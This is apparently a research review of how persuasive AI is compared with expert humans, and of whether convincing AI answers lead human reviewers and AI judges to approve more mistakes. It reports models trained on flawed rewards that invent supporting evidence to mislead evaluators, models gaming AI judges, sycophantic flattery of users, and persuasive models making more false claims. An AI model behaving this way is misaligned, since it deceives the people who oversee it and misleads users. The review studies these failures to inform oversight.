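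On average, AI was more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a lead of half a point, and the interval runs from about 1 point in people's favour to about 2 points in AI's.

The results behind this average vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Format may be one of those differences, since seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message. In an analysis that considered model, format and topic together, AI did about half a standard deviation better against people in conversations than in single messages. But the analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit the data too closely. It also implied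 that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did better against people than GPT-4 did, which is hard to believe.

Other early results suggested that AI was already better than most people who argue as a hobby. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...* (Linch, 2026) describes two tests based on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of a human comparison group. Researchers in Zurich later posted AI-written replies on the forum without telling its users, and their accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor, so lying may explain part of their success.

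### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI with skilled persuaders. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners.

In three of the experiments, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

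| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers with no preparation | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 online workers after four rounds | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international competitions, with about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
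| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations, with a week to prepare | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters included four world champions. They had three weeks' notice, voted on which policies to argue for, and earned more for each conversation the better they did relative to AI. With these advantages, they were 3.6 points ahead of random laypeople but 4.6 points behind AI. AI also led on each of the ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

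The researchers found little sign that these averages hid anyone as good as AI. Among 275 people in the first two experiments, the best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person precisely, so the method pulled individual estimates towards the group's average. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (some debaters had two) were significantly above AI's. If everyone had been as good as AI, about 16 would have been that high by chance. An exceptional persuader could still have gone unnoticed, but such people can't have been common.

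For the second experiment, 43 debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain of 1.0 point that could easily be chance. Their deficit against the AI models in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

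The fourth experiment measured real donations. Listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. In the June version of the paper, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence. In the latest version, the difference is 14.7 pence, and AI is more than three times as effective as the canvassers. Linch objects that gifts of less than a pound may be a poor guide to larger donations. Giving away pennies that they did not have an hour earlier costs listeners very little.

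### Holding AI to human length and speed

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds on each. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. At those rates, AI would write about 1,760 words over six exchanges, the median conversation length, and a debater would write about 320.

In the second experiment, the researchers also tested AI under human limits. They delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

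next target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average length so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has finished 40% of its conversations with an average of 60 words. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. AI without the limits did 4.2 points better than AI with them. Because listeners were randomly assigned to one version or the other, this is good evidence that the limits caused the drop in persuasiveness.

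The tie also suggests that AI was no more persuasive than a well-coached champion when both wrote the same amount. The length limit may have put the models at a slight disadvantage, because they had to write shorter arguments than they normally do. The debaters also worked under unusual conditions, since they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the listener had replied.

### Whether the number of facts explains the lead

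Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think AI won because it gave listeners more information. Under the limits, AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the partner understood them fell about half as much.

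Claim density also correlated closely with persuasive effect across the human and AI groups, with an R² of 0.89 for all claims and 0.75 for accurate claims alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a person or an AI no longer made a clear difference.

This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together. The R² describes the averages of a small number of groups, and groups that made more claims also tended to write more words. Any other benefit of writing more, such as answering every objection the listener raises, could produce a similar R².

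The coached debaters' results are hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of about 4.5. The limited AI made about 12 claims but only tied with them. When the researchers included the limited AI in their analysis, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. The debaters may therefore have used each claim better, or had other strengths that the count misses.

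The number of claims alone doesn't explain the size of AI's loss either. The Decoder reported that each extra claim in the earlier British study added about 0.3 points on average. At that rate, AI would have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost only 4.2. Extra claims may add less once someone has already read a dozen.

Chen, Kalla and Le found no clear link between citing evidence and persuasion in conversations with four newer models. Opinions moved less when the model challenged the person directly or admitted uncertainty and trade-offs. These are only correlations, and a model may argue harder with someone who is already resisting. But if admitting uncertainty does make a model less convincing, training on approval would discourage it.

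Listeners may also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued against people's views on everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine.

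This could explain part of the effect of the limits. Although the researchers did not tell listeners who their partner was, an instant 294-word reply is a strong clue that it is an AI. Under the limits, listeners rated AI 7.5 points more human-like, so more of them may have believed they were talking to a person and argued back. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues chose not to ask listeners whether they thought their partner was human, because the question could have affected later conversations.

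Separating these explanations would take a different experiment. Researchers could keep replies at 294 words and randomly vary whether a conversation contains 12 claims or 37, filling the remaining space with stories or reasoning. Other groups could receive long replies after a delay, or short ones immediately. Chen, Kalla and Le point out that forbidding a model to use facts may make it argue worse in other ways, so the version with fewer claims would need to be equally well written.

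Claims are a less likely explanation for donations. Earlier research found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. In the charity experiment, the researchers told Claude to explain what a donation achieves, but listeners rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques measured, including six it was not told to use. Its largest lead was in helping people form a concrete plan to give.

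### How long the effects lasted

In September 2026 the researchers invited their listeners to a follow-up survey, which they had not preregistered. Typically five to ten months after the policy experiments, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Listeners from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on their donations.

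Most of the fading probably happens early. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, about 1% would be left after five months. In the 2026 contests, about 15% of AI's effect remained after a typical period of five to ten months. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues.

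Feelings towards political opponents seem to return to normal even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute chat with an AI, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The political chat made participants warmer towards Republicans, but most of the difference had disappeared a week later.

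Some effects last longer. Linch cites an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found a larger shift after two weeks than immediately after the conversation. But that study had only about 50 participants, and the later result was barely significant after the researchers removed two outliers. The conspiracy result is more convincing. Someone who learns that a supposed fact is false may have less reason to return to the old belief than someone who was persuaded to change their view on pensions.

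### Which ceilings remain

The 2026 contests show that human skill is not a general ceiling on persuasion, at least in short text conversations between strangers. The UK AI Security Institute, which employs several of the researchers, describes the result this way in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

People may still be better at other kinds of persuasion. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) places AI between experts and the very best human persuaders in the lab, and between ordinary people and professionals in the real world. His definition of persuasion includes building movements and influencing people over long relationships, not just changing an opinion in one chat. His main evidence is that AI adoption has been no faster in businesses that depend on persuasion than in other office work. Slow adoption could have other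 causes, such as rules or habit, but no experiment has tested AI against the kind of persuader he means, such as a gifted politician meeting someone in person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also acknowledge that people may do better with an audience that already knows and trusts them.

Human ability may also still be a ceiling for short messages. AI beat people by writing more than they did, and it only tied with them when it had to write as little. It is therefore possible that neither people nor AI can make a 50-word message much more persuasive than a coached champion can. This would fit the earlier finding that AI models were no better than people at writing short political messages.

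Speech would probably reduce AI's advantage. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater could say 54 words in about 20 seconds, while AI would need two minutes to say its usual 294. If both sides had equal speaking time, AI could not win by producing more words. Voices, faces and rapport might then matter more. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled listening on a video call did not help persuade people.

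Reading time also limits how much AI can say in a text conversation. At about 240 words a minute, AI's 1,760 words take seven minutes to read, half of a typical conversation. If the whole 4.2-point gain over the limited version came from tripling the number of claims, and tripling it again would add the same amount, another 4.2 points would require about 114 claims and 5,400 words. A reader would need 23 minutes to get through them. Few people would read that much in a chat, so better models may have to choose their facts more carefully instead of adding more of them.

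Listeners in the contests shifted by an average of 12.9 points in 14 minutes. This raises the minimum estimate of how far people can be persuaded, but the contests did not test the upper limit.

### Finding the limit of listeners

Researchers could look for this limit by increasing the amount of persuasion until opinions stopped changing. For example, they could randomly assign people to one, two, four or eight conversations about the same issue. Half would talk to a current model and half to the same model after extra training in persuasion. If opinions levelled off at the same point for both groups, the limit would probably lie in the listeners. Greater skill would still be making a difference if the model with extra training shifted opinions further before they levelled off.

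*Talk2AI* (2026) shows that repeated measurement is practical. The dataset contains more than 30,000 turns of conversation, with measures of persuasion after each session.

Fading between conversations could make listeners appear to have reached a limit when they had not. Suppose each conversation adds 12.9 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, a month later. The total after each conversation would be 12.9, then 18.1, then 20.1, and would never pass 21.5 points (12.9 / 0.6), even if listeners had no resistance. With conversations a day apart, less would fade and the total would level off higher. The experiment should therefore vary the gaps between conversations as well as their number.

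The choice of listeners matters too. AI's lead over people was 8.7 points among listeners at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Starting with people who clearly disagree would keep researchers from mistaking the top of the scale for a limit on persuasion. Some of the issues should also be unfamiliar, so that people have no settled view to defend.

Assuming a standard deviation of 20 points in final answers, as in the earlier calculation, each group would need about 1,570 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain from one step to the next. Testing four amounts of conversation with two versions of the model would take eight groups, or about 12,500 people. That is nearly twice the number of listeners in the 2026 contests, but far fewer than the 76,977 people in the British study.

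## Do more convincing answers lead people to approve more mistakes?

Only a few experiments have directly measured how often people approve wrong answers. They suggest that training can make wrong answers more convincing, and that people then approve more of them. Researchers dispute how often ordinary training has this effect. Even where it does, a more accurate model can offset it by giving fewer wrong answers.

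### A direct test with reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2024. They trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training.

In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers. The model chose an answer and argued for it. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. At 240 words a minute, they could read only about a fifth of the passage, so they had to rely partly on the model's argument. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

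The readers were 35 native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programmers were ten students with experience in Python. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, and dropped those who were inaccurate, careless or cheating. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar questions, and another on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they used the crude score that checked only the two easiest tests. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

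| Task and source of the reward | Rise in overall approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In programming, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs, because approval and the error rate rose by almost exactly the same amount. If the share of correct programs stays the same, approving one more wrong program raises both, while approving one more correct program raises approval and lowers the error rate.

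The first reading model increased evaluators' errors even more. By the same arithmetic, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 percentage points as a share of all answers, and approved right answers fell by about 5. Evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

### Separating persuasion from difficulty

False approval could also rise because the questions were harder. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that both versions of a model had got wrong. The comparison is especially clean in the reading task, where each question had only two possible answers, so both versions had picked the same wrong answer and differed only in how they argued for it.

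The evaluators did not know which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice. They tried at least as hard when judging the model after its training. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, while programmers spent slightly longer (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

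The researchers also trained models by rewarding only correct work. These models became more accurate, and false approval rose much less. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators' comments help explain what changed in the reading task. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or invented quotations that had nothing to do with its answer. After training, it still invented evidence, but that evidence supported its answer. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

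The programming result is harder to describe as persuasion, because the programs came with no argument. The trained model's programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed these tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

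A limit on how far people can be persuaded might therefore eventually stop the rise in approved mistakes on the reading task, but not on the programming task.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

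### A dispute about the training

The main objection to the experiment is that the models were trained without enough of the source text. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut most of each passage before the model was given it. They estimate that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded right.

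Under these conditions the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still raise its reward by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time regardless of the question.

They then fixed the problem for the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes by using a newer model that could read the whole passage, giving the passage to the reward model too, and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. When they brought back the shortened passages and kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

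*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that many developers with limited computing power also shorten their inputs. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice.

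The criticism weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, because a developer training a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document. The human results still show what happens when the reward depends on whether an answer seems plausible and not on whether it is correct. Developers may face a similar problem whenever the work is too long or too specialised for raters to check.

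Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so they did not measure how often people would approve the corrected model's wrong answers. The model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and it could have become both more accurate and more convincing when wrong.

The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that task.

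### Explanations that raise approval of right and wrong answers

Explanations can lead people to approve more mistakes even when nobody has trained the model to win approval. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the relevant facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

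Explanations made people follow the prediction more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. People's own accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to lower it, but they did not. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

This result is milder than Wen and colleagues' and perhaps closer to everyday use. The participants could read all the facts in a short table, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Reviewers of long or specialised work often lack that feedback.

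*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pattern among people who rated chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written mistakes pass. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the denser tasks.

### AI judges that approve convincing mistakes

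Convincing mistakes can also mislead the AI judges that developers use in training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer primary-school mathematics problems without working through them first, which kept its accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou then trained it to produce more answers of the kind it had approved.

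After two rounds, the judge approved 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The false approval rate rose from 65% to 91%. As in Wen and colleagues' control, the problem came from the reward. When Zhou based the reward on a check against the correct answer instead of the judge's verdict, approval did not become inflated and accuracy rose slightly.

Judges that played no part in the training also approved more of the wrong answers. A larger model from the same family approved 77% of them, up from 57%. A panel of three models from different developers, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, approved 55%, up from 44%. Training against the whole panel made things worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges. Adding more judges helps little if they all respond to the same signs of plausibility.

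The same result appears without further training. Zhou also had a model write 16 programs for each problem and kept the one the judge rated highest, much as in the earlier calculation with 16 answers. The gap between the judge's approval rate and the true success rate grew from 20 percentage points for a single program to 59 for the judge's top choice of 16. The share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

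Training did not always have this effect. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with a different model, approval became inflated in three of five runs and stayed roughly flat in the other two.

The judge still approved 72% of wrong answers when Zhou showed it the answer and told it to recompute the solution and reject anything uncertain. Requiring it to write down its own answer first cut this to 1%, even though it could still see the answer it was judging. The judge could solve these problems, but tended not to use that ability once it had seen a plausible solution.

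The method depends on a judge that can do the task. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested it with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge of short programs. One task was to merge overlapping or touching ranges of numbers. In two runs, 90 and 93 of 96 programs failed hidden tests but received high scores. Many of them merged ranges that did not touch, and the judge once quoted the faulty line to justify a perfect score. When the judge wrote its own solution first, no wrong programs received high scores.

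On a second task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and writing it first increased the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. A judge's size was a poor predictor of its reliability. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the first task on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 solved it in one of three. With the ordinary procedure, only four faulty programs fooled the smaller model.

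Having judges answer the question themselves first also helps in other settings, but by less. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten AI judges on answers with persuasive explanations. Answering first increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, and telling them to judge conservatively increased it by 25%. The conservative instruction helped one judge by 23 percentage points and slightly hurt another.

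The experiments matter for human oversight because developers use AI judges in place of human raters. If a model learns to satisfy a plausible-sounding standard in training, its human reviewers will face the resulting mistakes. Zhou did not test whether people would approve the same mistakes, and their weaknesses may differ from those of AI judges.

### Whether persuasive models say more that is false

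If models persuade partly by saying false things, people's approval may become less reliable as models grow more persuasive. The large British study of political conversations gives mixed evidence. Its July 2025 preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reported that about 81% of claims across all the models were accurate. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample.

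Accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to present facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. Choosing replies with a reward model that predicted opinion change lowered accuracy by 2 points. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 5 points but barely increased persuasiveness.

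The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained between six and seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

Even so, the false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. When they told one model to use invented information, its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test, though, because that instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

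A plausible explanation is that models run out of good evidence. Someone who has to produce 25 supporting facts in a few minutes will probably include some doubtful ones, and so might a model. Persuasion would then reduce accuracy as a side effect. Developers could in principle avoid this by training models to make only claims they can support, although such models might say less and persuade less.

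Listeners were a weak safeguard against false claims. In the 2026 contests with expert persuaders, listeners' sense of being lied to was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated as accurate ones with opinion change and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

Training on raters' satisfaction may therefore reward a model for giving more information and do little to penalize its errors. But a model can be more persuasive without making more false claims. Accuracy varied widely between models in the 2026 contests, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. The listeners also were not told to look for mistakes, whereas Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators to find them.

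### Sycophancy as a case from real products

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the clearest example so far of human approval favouring worse answers in a widely used product. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

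The checks that followed did not stop the release. The company's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. Its release process had no dedicated test for sycophancy at the time. The case fits the earlier warning that training and evaluation can fail together when both depend on what people like.

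This case is only partial evidence about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues distinguish between ratings by paid annotators and feedback from users, and accept that optimising for user feedback has already misled people in real products. Annotators may follow detailed instructions about accuracy, while users may click thumbs-up just because an answer pleased them. The public also noticed the problem quickly because the flattery was so obvious, and a milder version might have stayed in use.

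Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a milder and more common behaviour, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming others. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

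Ratings like those could be used to train the next model. However, the study did not measure a false approval rate in the strict sense, because a quarrel between friends has no verifiably correct answer. People preferred advice that made them less willing to put things right, which is worse by most standards but is not a factual error.

Sycophancy requires little persuasive skill, so a limit on how persuasive models can be would not remove it. Better arguments could still make it worse, for instance if a model found sophisticated reasons for a user's mistaken belief.

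### When better models outweigh more convincing mistakes

A rise in false approval does not necessarily mean that more errors get through, because a better model makes fewer mistakes in the first place. Let c be the share of work that is correct, s the share of correct work that reviewers approve, and f the false approval rate. The share of approved work that is wrong is then:

(1 − c)·f / [c·s + (1 − c)·f]

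Suppose a model does 1,000 tasks and gets 900 right. Reviewers approve 95% of the correct work, or 855 pieces, and 30% of the wrong work, or 30 pieces. Errors make up 30 of the 885 approvals, or 3.4%. If the mistakes become more convincing and reviewers approve half of them, errors make up 50 of the 905 approvals, or 5.5%.

| Share of work that is correct | False approval rate | Errors among approved work |
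|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 30% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 100% | 5.2% |

If the model also improves to 95% correct, errors fall to 2.7% of approved work, even when reviewers approve 50% of its mistakes. If they approved every mistake, the share would still be slightly below 5.5%.

The ratio of wrong to correct work among approvals equals the original ratio multiplied by f/s, where f is the share of wrong work that gets approved and s is the share of correct work that gets approved. If f rises from 30% to 50% and s stays the same, the original ratio has to fall by 40% to keep the ratio among approvals unchanged. A model that was 90% correct would need to reach 93.75%. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, false approval rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, but the models' accuracy barely improved, so it did not offset the rise.

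By contrast, the corrected training by Chandna and colleagues raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, which cut the ratio of wrong to correct answers by about 63%. Suppose people had approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before this training, the rate Wen and colleagues measured for their own untrained model. Under the same formula, approval would then have become a better sign of correctness even if people had approved every wrong answer afterwards, as long as they still approved correct answers as often as before.

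Zhou derives a similar limit for AI judges. The approval rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When accuracy was about 20%, the approval rate exceeded it by 74 points, out of a possible 79 or so. When the model could reason before answering and started at 84% accuracy, the difference was only 9 points, but the judge still approved 54% of the remaining mistakes.

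Reviewers can become worse at catching mistakes even as users encounter fewer of them. If 90% of a model's answers are correct and reviewers approve 30% of the wrong ones, review reduces the error rate from 10% to 3.4%, a cut of about two-thirds. If 95% are correct and reviewers approve half of the wrong ones, review reduces the rate from 5% to 2.7%, a cut of less than half. The final error rate is lower in the second case only because the model makes fewer mistakes. Weaker review matters most for rare, serious mistakes, which high average accuracy may not prevent.

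People also tend to give better models harder work. If a model is 95% accurate on last year's tasks but only 70% accurate on the new ones, and reviewers approve half of its wrong answers, 18% of the approved work on the new tasks is wrong. Giving a model more work can also lead to more approved errors, even if each approval is more likely to be right. Ten thousand tasks at 95% accuracy, with half of the wrong answers approved, leave 250 approved errors, compared with 30 from the original thousand.

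## Do results from paid volunteers carry over to people reviewing AI work?

Most measurements of how persuasive AI has become come from paid volunteers who read a message or held a conversation. Sceptics argue that such people are unusually easy to persuade, and the weak results of AI campaigning in recent elections support them. But sceptics mainly attribute those results to the difficulty of getting people's attention, and reviewers have to look at a model's work before they can approve it. In that respect reviewers are more like paid volunteers than like voters, although unlike most volunteers they can check the work.

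### Why sceptics doubt the experiments

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change minds in experiments but calls this the "easy" part. He thinks getting people's attention is harder, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating a chatbot's text costs very little, so most of the AI figure is presumably the cost of reaching people.

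In an October 2026 assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch gives more weight to his overall impression of AI's real-world effects than to the experiments, which he considers contrived. But he suspects experiments understate what models could do, partly because researchers accept ethical limits that a manipulative campaign would ignore.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that AI's success at persuading people in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. He points out that volunteers have agreed to a long conversation full of information. He thinks they probably don't hold their views very strongly, and that they treat the AI as a trusted source by default. He calls this "easy-mode persuasion".

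### AI campaigning in the 2026 midterms

Much of Tadepalli's evidence comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which a few campaigns used chatbots to text voters. He reports that one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied kept texting for an hour or more. That is about 2 or 3 of every 1,000 voters targeted. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in Science, similarly reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics.

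With so few replies, even a very persuasive chatbot would be nearly useless to a campaign. If a chatbot moved everyone who replied by 12.9 points (AI's average effect in the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues) and moved nobody else, the average shift among all targeted voters would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. The low reply rate therefore doesn't show that the chatbots failed to persuade the people they talked to. Tadepalli gives no measurement of those people's opinions.

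According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns used chatbots to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", told CBS News that he used them to help people feel listened to. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that also collected data on what each voter wanted. Some people in the texting industry told NPR that this would revolutionise campaigning, while others thought texts would remain a limited and annoying tool.

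Campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms as in the 2024 elections, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The total had grown quickly from the figure in the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), which identified at least 164 such ads by early September.

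Tadepalli writes that Republicans did about 90% of this spending and then lost badly. According to Deck, however, 90% was Republican-affiliated groups' share of the ads, not their share of the money. The correction makes little difference to the argument, because most of the spending in the September count was also pro-Republican. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

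These ads are a poor test of how well AI can argue. The Wesleyan count includes any ad a campaign generated or enhanced with AI tools, so a person may have written the script and used AI only for the pictures. Viewers also can't raise objections and get answers, as they could in a conversation.

Tadepalli also argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This makes a large Republican gain from AI unlikely, but it can't rule out an effect of a few tenths of a point. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons unrelated to persuasion.

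Covert influence campaigns have had trouble finding an audience too. OpenAI's first report on them described five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, according to Tadepalli, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Today's models are much more capable than the ones those operations used. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether they change public opinion.

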